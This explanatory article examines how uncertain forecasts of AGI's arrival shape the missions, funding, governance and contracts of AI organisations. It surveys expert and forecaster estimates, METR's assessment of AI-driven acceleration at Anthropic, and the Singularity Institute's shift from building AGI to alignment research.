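# How uncertain AGI timelines shape the missions of AI organisations

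## What an AGI mission is and where the date enters it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Several organisations exist to build it, or to make sure it goes well once somebody does. The Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, started in 2000. DeepMind followed in London in 2010, OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), human-level AGI has gone over the past decade from far-fetched speculation to something many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach within ten years.

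An organisation's mission is the purpose it states for itself. Some missions are legally binding, and others are only published on a website. Unlike the founders of a hospital, the founders of an AGI organisation commit themselves to an event without knowing when it will happen or how anyone will recognise it. They cannot wait to find out, because investors ask when they will get their money back and chip suppliers want orders. So the founding documents and contracts contain a guess about the date, which is sometimes stated and often only implied.

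### Two definitions that disagree

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough as a description, but it leaves much open as a target. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones, and "most" could refer to a share of tasks, jobs or wages. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, but the definition doesn't settle whether a system that can't do physical work could qualify. It also sets no limit on cost and doesn't specify who decides whether a system qualifies. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that OpenAI's wording, unlike several academic definitions, does not explicitly stress generality.

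The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, needed a tighter definition of AGI for the survey it reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The institute asked panel members when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

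Suppose a company keeps a system for internal use that does better work than the average programmer, lawyer or factory manager, but does not beat the top tenth of those professions. OpenAI's definition might well cover it. The institute's would not, because it requires a system to be on sale and to beat the top tenth. Now suppose a system on open sale beats the top tenth at every desk job but cannot do physical work. It meets the institute's definition but could still fail OpenAI's, depending on how much of the economy's valuable work is physical. Since each definition can exclude a system that the other includes, adding a few years to a forecast made under one does not convert it into a forecast under the other.

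Earlier attempts had the same problem. Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, deliberately avoided the term AGI and asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions in which most people work.

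### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It is properly a set of probabilities spread over many years, though people tend to quote a single year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts of one large survey of AI researchers produce such a forecast. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance by 2032. The analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The year most people quote is the median forecast, where the combined curve crosses 50%.

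Two founders with the same median date for AGI should sometimes found quite different organisations. Suppose both give 2040, but the first puts a 10% chance on AGI arriving by 2037 and a 90% chance by 2043, while the second puts 10% on its arriving by 2029 and 90% by 2090. The first can leave the safety rules for a few years and can raise money for a project of known length. The second needs the rules ready almost at once, and also needs an organisation that could survive another sixty years without reaching its goal.

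Genewein and colleagues write that the mean or median prediction "may not be very informative for decision-making". AI progress may compound, in which case a small error in the assumed growth rate would produce a very large error in the predicted outcome. A forecast also need not treat AGI's eventual arrival as certain. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which leaves a 20% chance that it comes later or never.

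### Vague, distant or contested

People may doubt an AGI mission for one of three reasons. The goal may be vague, with no agreed test for having reached it. It may be distant, which here means that it has no agreed date. Or it may be contested, because people disagree about whether it is possible or whether anyone should want it.

In other fields, a goal can easily be distant, vague or contested without being all three. Landing people on Mars is distant but not vague, since everyone will know when it has happened. Promoting public welfare is vague, because no official will ever be able to name the day it was finished. Cloning a human being is contested, though the test for success would be simple.

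AGI has all three problems, and they reinforce one another. Vagueness alone can move the date by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at all tasks and got a median of 2047. When they asked about all occupations, the median was 2116. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near, possible or already here to people using different definitions without saying so.

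*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that better AI will settle what counts as AGI. The paper borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term whose use mixes description with appraisal, so that no amount of evidence ends the argument over where it applies. Its example is a research team's 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. If that is the usual pattern, a contract that depends on the arrival of AGI will produce a dispute however capable the systems become.

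People object to the goal itself for several reasons. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature because the intermediate capabilities it would depend on are not yet in place. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human abilities are far from general, so building a machine to match them is too narrow a goal. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may be within reach in a decade or less, but they also allow that it may turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. If AGI is one more useful product, there is much less reason to build an unusual organisation around it.

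### What research on unclear goals has found

Scholars of public administration have a name for the first of these problems, goal ambiguity: the leeway for interpretation that a goal, or a set of goals, allows. For a long time they asserted that government agencies suffer from it and rarely measured it. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, worked out four measures. Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, explains how they applied them to 115 agencies:

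- how hard the mission statement is to read, by a standard readability index;
- how many pages of rules the agency issues for each page of legislation that governs it;
- what share of its performance indicators are subjective or count workload, as opposed to measuring results objectively;
- how many goals, long-term and annual, compete for priority.

In a companion paper, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005), Chun and Rainey compared these measures with federal employees' ratings of their own agencies in a 2000 survey. Employees gave lower ratings on all four outcomes (managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work) where a mission left much room for interpretation in turning it into rules or in judging progress. Having many competing goals was associated with lower ratings for managerial effectiveness only. Jung notes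 that hard-to-read mission statements were associated with better ratings for managerial effectiveness and customer service.

A grand but vague mission statement may therefore do little harm. Problems are associated with having no agreed way to turn the mission into instructions or to check progress, which is where AGI missions are weakest. The evidence is correlational, though, and consists largely of employees' opinions. Jung's own study of 767 federal programmes instead used scores from the White House budget office, and again found lower scores where goals were less clear. One of Jung's measures, "time-specification" ambiguity, identifies goals that a programme lists as both annual and long-term, with no steps in between, so it cannot show how an unknown arrival date affects an organisation.

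Vague goals can also be useful. Jung reviews political science research which holds that legislators often need ambiguous language to assemble a majority, and that clearer goals bring more conflict among those who must carry them out. The founders of an AGI organisation are in a similar position when they recruit investors, engineers and safety researchers who would not agree on the details. But vagueness may do harm later. Jeong and Song (2025), in *Navigating ambiguity in crisis*, analysed 6,552 responses from South Korean public employees in 2019 and 2020 and found that COVID-19 worsened the harm that ambiguous goals did to performance.

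It is uncertain how far any of this applies to companies. In *Consequences of goal ambiguity in public organizations* (2006), Chun and Rainey report that earlier surveys had found no difference between public and private managers in how clear they rated their goals, which surprised specialists.

### Decisions that depend on the date

The date by which a founder expects AGI first affects how the organisation is funded. A founder who expects it in five years can ask investors to wait, but one who expects it in thirty needs patrons, a rich parent company or an income. The expected date also determines whether to sell products along the way. Products are a distraction if AGI is expected soon, but over a longer wait they pay the wages, and they also bring in customers and managers who care about next quarter.

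It is harder to decide who should control the organisation, because the answer depends on when the critical moment will come. Founders who think it is close may reasonably want to keep control until it has passed. Over forty years, founders retire, quarrel or sell, so the organisation needs a form of control that outlasts them. Safety rules are also hard to time, because strict rules slow a company down as soon as they apply but protect nobody if they start too late.

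A wrong guess about when AGI will arrive is easiest to price when buying computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar of hardware grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, as it has for six decades. At that rate, a buyer who waits five years gets between seven and eight times as much computation for the same money. A company that orders far too early therefore wastes most of what it spends, while one that orders too late may have no hardware to train on when it matters.

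### Three ways to write a rule for an unknown date

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when AI systems can do a specified task, whatever the year. A swimming pool uses a similar rule when it lets children of any age into the deep end once they can swim a length.

A declaration trigger takes effect when a named person or body declares that AGI has been reached. Similarly, cricketers leave the field for bad light when the umpires decide it is too dark.

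A fixed term is a right or duty that ends on a calendar date, whatever AI can do by then. In the same way, a parking ticket expires at three o'clock whether or not the driver has finished shopping.

Capability triggers, declaration triggers and fixed terms each handle a different part of the uncertainty. A capability trigger works well for a distant goal, but only if someone can write a test for it, so it fails when the goal is vague. A declaration trigger deals with a vague goal by appointing a judge, but whoever gains or loses by the ruling then has a large financial stake in the judge's independence. The Forecasting Research Institute combined the two in its survey question, which listed detailed capabilities and left the decision to a majority of the panel. A fixed term needs neither test nor judge, but its drafters are betting on the date, and the term may end a year before AGI arrives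 or have decades left to run afterwards. None of these devices helps much when the goal is contested. If AGI proves impossible, for example, a capability trigger never fires and the organisation goes on waiting.

### Public benefit corporations

Some AGI companies also rely on a legal form, the public benefit corporation, to protect their mission. This is a US for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects alongside the shareholders' financial interests.

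The duty has no date and requires no test for AGI, which suits an uncertain goal, but it is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public cannot sue, even if the company's stated purpose is to benefit them.

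A July 2026 ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery shows how much freedom directors of a public benefit corporation have. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two funds that could lift their stake from about 25% to about 85%. The price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in 2021, and other shareholders sued. The directors of an ordinary company that sells control must seek the best price reasonably available, but the court held that this standard does not govern a public benefit corporation and dismissed the suit. Directors of a public benefit corporation satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve. This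 standard protects a board that considers the mission, whether it then refuses a higher bid or takes it.

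## How far apart the expert estimates are, and why

At the start of 2026, prominent forecasts of AGI ran from the end of that year to 2116. The people at both ends know a great deal about AI and have often read the same evidence. An organisation that needs a date for its plans has to understand why they disagree to pick one sensibly.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has the longest series of answers, having put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third round, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The medians that Grace and colleagues reported, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, come from this round. For both questions, machines had to be better and cheaper than human workers. Only a year earlier, the median for occupations was 2164, according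 to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The group ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the round's medians as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The median for tasks was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so most of the shift came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were held before and after ChatGPT's release.

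Both new dates call for some caution. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, got replies from about 10%, and kept 1,580 of those replies. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also 21 months old at publication, a long time in this field.

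Expert dates have not moved steadily earlier either. The experts polled in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* put the even-odds date between 2040 and 2050, with a 90% chance by 2075. The latest poll, after more than a decade of rapid progress, gives 2042, which is within the same range. The comparison is loose because the two polls asked different people differently worded questions.

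### What forecasters, markets and company heads expect

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", generalists who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

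The 2050 figure applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Multiplying their conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability therefore passes 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate, because the institute took medians of separate answers.

Amateur forecasters expect AGI sooner. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast in early 2026 was 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The article misstates the result of the 2023 researcher survey by seven years, so it is not the most reliable source. But AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a similar date, 2030, from an aggregate of Metaculus and another forecasting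 site, Manifold.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, now gives some of the earliest dates of any group that publishes its reasoning. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means, roughly, that an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

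Most heads of AI laboratories give forecasts in the same range. TechBullion reports that at Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI would probably come within a few years and possibly by 2027. Elon Musk of xAI said it could come by the end of 2026, having earlier predicted 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, putting the chance at about 50% by 2030. Sam Altman's OpenAI has published a target instead of a forecast. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment.

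Some people with similar experience expect AGI to take longer. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, puts it a decade away because he thinks today's AI agents are not close to general ability.

### Definitions, wording and arithmetic

Part of this spread seems to come from how the question is asked rather than from different views about AI. The researchers who answered in December 2024 put the automation of all occupations 56 years after the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents who had considered the two questions together would probably have given much closer dates. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers say they do not know why the gap is so large.

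Definitions also differ in whether the system must be on sale. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires this, but Lifland and colleagues' superhuman researcher could be used only within a single company. AI research could therefore be fully automated in 2027 without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

Some forecasters don't define AGI. The final prediction for the coming year in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the venture investor Nathan Benaich, reads only "AGI 2027". Benaich scores his old predictions, and rated last year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody can score this one. Other critics argue that AGI is not a usable milestone at all.

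Even with a fixed definition, estimates depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half of its 2023 respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%. It gave the others a year and asked for the chance. According to the raw answers Adamczewski sets out for the tasks question, respondents who named a year gave a median of 20 years away. Among those who named a probability, the median was only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. This two-decade gap is about as large as the change in the date over eight years of surveys.

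The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so forecasters have to predict how readily their colleagues will be persuaded as well as how the technology will develop. Questions of this kind can also lead to reporting errors. According to forum comments on the panel's launch, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving a similar question.

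Analysts then have to combine hundreds of answers into one curve, and the result depends on the method. AI Impacts averages everyone's probability for each year. An average barely changes when a very doubtful researcher is replaced by an extremely doubtful one. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and the average of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%. Adamczewski instead took the median and merged the questions about tasks and occupations. Together, these changes moved the year with a 20% chance from 2031, the published figure for tasks, to 2048. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better method and prefers it mainly for convenience.

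A single figure for the occupations question is close to meaningless. Respondents' estimates for 2080 and 2100 formed one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a number in the middle describes neither group.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Where researchers work partly predicts what they expect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. This could be because laboratory staff see unreleased models, or because people who expect AGI soon choose to work where it is being built. Interviews with 25 people cannot separate the two explanations. Polls of AI safety specialists probably have a selection problem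 too, since few people choose to work on a danger they think is sixty years away.

Disagreement within a single group is nearly as wide. Among the researchers AI Impacts asked in 2023 to name the year when machines would do every task, the 15th percentile answer was seven years away and the 85th percentile answer was fifty. The median of such a poll can look precise even when the answers are decades apart.

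Some forecasters also have a financial or other interest in the date they predict. An early date helps the head of an AI laboratory raise capital and justify ordering computing power years in advance. Benaich invests in technology companies. The AI Futures Project has no shares to sell, but its forecasters want the industry to pause, and a near date makes the case for a pause more urgent. Discarding forecasts because of these interests would be a mistake, because the people with the largest stake also tend to have the best view of the evidence, and their recent forecasts have been more accurate than those of neutral parties.

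### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Even after accounting for question wording and sampling, experts disagree substantially about how much AI will speed up AI research. If AI systems do a growing share of that research, each improvement helps produce the next, and AGI arrives much sooner. In its full form, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, this is called recursive self-improvement. But if slow experiments or scarce chips limit progress, faster researchers make little difference and the old trend continues.

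At the start of 2026, experts disagreed about how likely AI progress was to accelerate soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Later in the year, the analyst Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

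The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

METR's public report centres on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark tests into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than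 working alone.

An outsider setting a date in the summer of 2026 lacked the evidence from unreleased models that made insiders expect AGI sooner. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model.

There are several reasons to be wary of the factor of two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other defensible analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to do best. Progress may also have been unusually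 slow in the baseline years. In informal polls, employees reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest model, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

Readers also have to take much of the argument on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

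It is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic's scores rose faster without a matching change in the growth of computing power. It is much less certain how much of the increase came from AI, and even less certain whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in that finding.

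### How one group's forecast moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons each time it changes its forecast, so readers can see why the dates move. The table shows the forecasts of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project previously used the term "superhuman coder" for a similar milestone.

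| Forecast made | Milestone | Lifland's date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | Rebuilt model, with less early speed-up from AI |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Faster progress on long coding tasks |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | Little change, but more methods |
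| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace |

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision rebuilt its model of how AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. AI had not slowed down before the revision, and the forecasters said better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

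New evidence then brought the date forward again. The project relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one new model that he reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

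By August the project had a simpler method to use alongside the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a software engineer, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

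The method's weakness is its starting value, which researchers cannot yet measure well, let alone forecast. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of about 4, while a METR study of developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because of who had chosen to take part. If the starting value is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower limit, the growth needed is from 0.04 to 19, or almost nine doublings. With everything else the same, the date becomes the spring of 2030, two years later.

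METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is about what you get if you credit AI with 80% of the extra pace. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and now all of the post's forecasters thought 2027 likely. Lifland's view shifted even more, as his median in August had been 2030 for an AI that merely writes the code.

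The forecasters' new date rests partly on the model that had just failed. They selected its simulated futures that matched METR's figures and got a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters could not determine why the model had been wrong, and they published quickly, warning of possible errors. All of this also depends on METR's central estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3, or by one of 3. At 1.3, the same calculation would attribute to AI a speed-up of only about 1.24.

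### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

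Past forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics give an idea of the size of the errors. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, yet AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

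In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that AI had already reached 3.1 hours.

The company heads do worse when their forecasts are graded strictly by deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one hit among five settled predictions. The misses include Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five well-known predictions are a tiny sample, and the result does not really contradict Todd's, because a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss under strict grading but is still fairly good guidance for someone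 planning ten years ahead.

Todd's comparison shows that many forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores and revenue would rise over a year and a half, but it doesn't test an AGI date of 2035 or 2050, because neither year has arrived. It would count directly against their AGI dates only if reaching AGI required nothing beyond further progress of the same kind. A forecaster can badly underestimate progress on FrontierMath and still be right that running a company or a hospital ward requires abilities that FrontierMath does not measure.

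The economic forecasts partly support that view. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Because definitions of AGI usually refer to economic work, these accurate forecasts matter as much as the failed ones on mathematics.

The missed predictions are also less independent than they look. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last. Todd's early forecasts often assumed a rate between the slower and faster trends, but the faster trend continued. If others made the same choice, their dozens of missed predictions are closer to one shared mistake.

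Few long-range AGI forecasts can be checked yet. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing computer hardware with the brain. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, though Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions can't be judged for a few more years.

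### What a planner can use

At the end of 2026, a founder can find estimates for the arrival of AGI of 2027 from the AI Futures Project, the early 2030s from Metaculus and some time after 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The gap of more than twenty years is longer than most commercial contracts, and a venture capital fund typically has only about ten years to return its investors' money. If the parties to an agreement write a fixed date into it, some well-informed group will already think that date is badly wrong when they sign.

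Relying on a single forecaster still leaves a wide range of dates. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A company would need to be ready within a year and still be solvent in four decades to cover that range.

Median forecasts also change faster than organisations can. Lifland's went from 2030 to 2032 and back to 2030 within a year, and then to 2027 for a harder milestone. Changing a company's ownership or renegotiating a large contract can easily take longer. A board that rebuilt its plans around each revision would never finish, so it would do better to consider how each rule it adopts would work if AGI came in 2028 or had still not come by 2060.

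## The Singularity Institute: a nonprofit that stopped trying to build AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" was their word for the creation of an intelligence greater than human. The institute had no investors and relied mainly on donations. Until 2006, its tax returns stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building such an AI.

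### A deadline set by another technology

Yudkowsky (2000) had set out the reasoning in *The Plan to Singularity* a few months before the institute opened. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and overtake people through recursive self-improvement. His target date was 2010, and preferably 2005. He chose these dates as deadlines, not as the most likely dates, because he wanted seed AI to arrive before nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, which he expected to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity.

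Yudkowsky's forecasts explain the hurry. In 1999 he put the most realistic date for a self-improving AI at 2020, and for a war fought with nanotechnology at some time before 2015, so the AI would come at least five years too late. In a mailing-list post that September, *Re: Singularity?* (1999), he described 2020 as the date other researchers could build one by "if I'm not running things".

Yudkowsky at first thought that meeting the deadline would take a large effort. He believed a couple of dozen people could probably reach the goal given unlimited time, but he did not expect to have it. So he proposed free AI software that would make programming cheaper, in the hope that a whole industry would improve it for profit. He had dropped that idea by the time the institute was running. In a note he added to the plan, he explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought a small private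 team might be enough.

He also came to expect success sooner. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a range that ended in 2020 and called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. He believed he had worked out how to build the AI on a cluster of ordinary computers, and he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that the brain uses so many neurons at once largely because each is slow, at about 200 operations a second, and that a faster machine could do the same steps one after another.

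That year the institute guessed that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, uses this forecast as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky's later ones. Garfinkel admits to deliberately picking unfavourable examples, and Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Still, the institute based its first plans on these dates, all of which were wrong.

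### From building AI to making it safe

Building AGI quickly made sense only if a very intelligent AI would also be good. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the founders had assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

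The institute changed course gradually. Its stated purpose already included the word "Friendly", and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, analysed how to design a benevolent AI while he still meant to build one soon. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls that noticing the problem had not slowed him down. He finally accepted in late 2002 that he did not know how to build a safe AI and would have to stop until he did. He had argued that if he paused for safety, careless rivals would get there first, but he now thought that being ahead of them would not protect him or anyone else from his own mistake.

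Yudkowsky had changed his view of how difficult and dangerous it was to build AGI, and his account does not mention when he expected AGI to arrive. Garfinkel complains that when Yudkowsky writes about his early errors, he discusses safety but not his failed predictions about nanotechnology and AI.

A commenter on the 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, objected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. The commenter concluded that anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another reader answered that there was no point in being first to build an AI that would do harm.

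The institute gave up building AGI gradually. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still describing the few brilliant programmers he would need. In 2008 the institute helped start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. Even the 2013 mission statement, as quoted by Timelines Wiki, allowed MIRI to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence" if necessary. By then the original target date had passed, and the institute had spent several years on conferences, blogs and courses in clear thinking.

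### A new name and a turn to mathematics

In December 2012 the institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. As part of the deal it agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. *We Are Now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2013) adds that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan name, and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. The institute has since kept its new name, which commits it to little, through two more changes of strategy.

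MIRI also cut back its public outreach and put most of its effort into mathematics. One problem it studied was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI will rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe, and the new version will also act only on proofs. The AI must then trust that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the AI cannot approve a successor that reasons just as it does.

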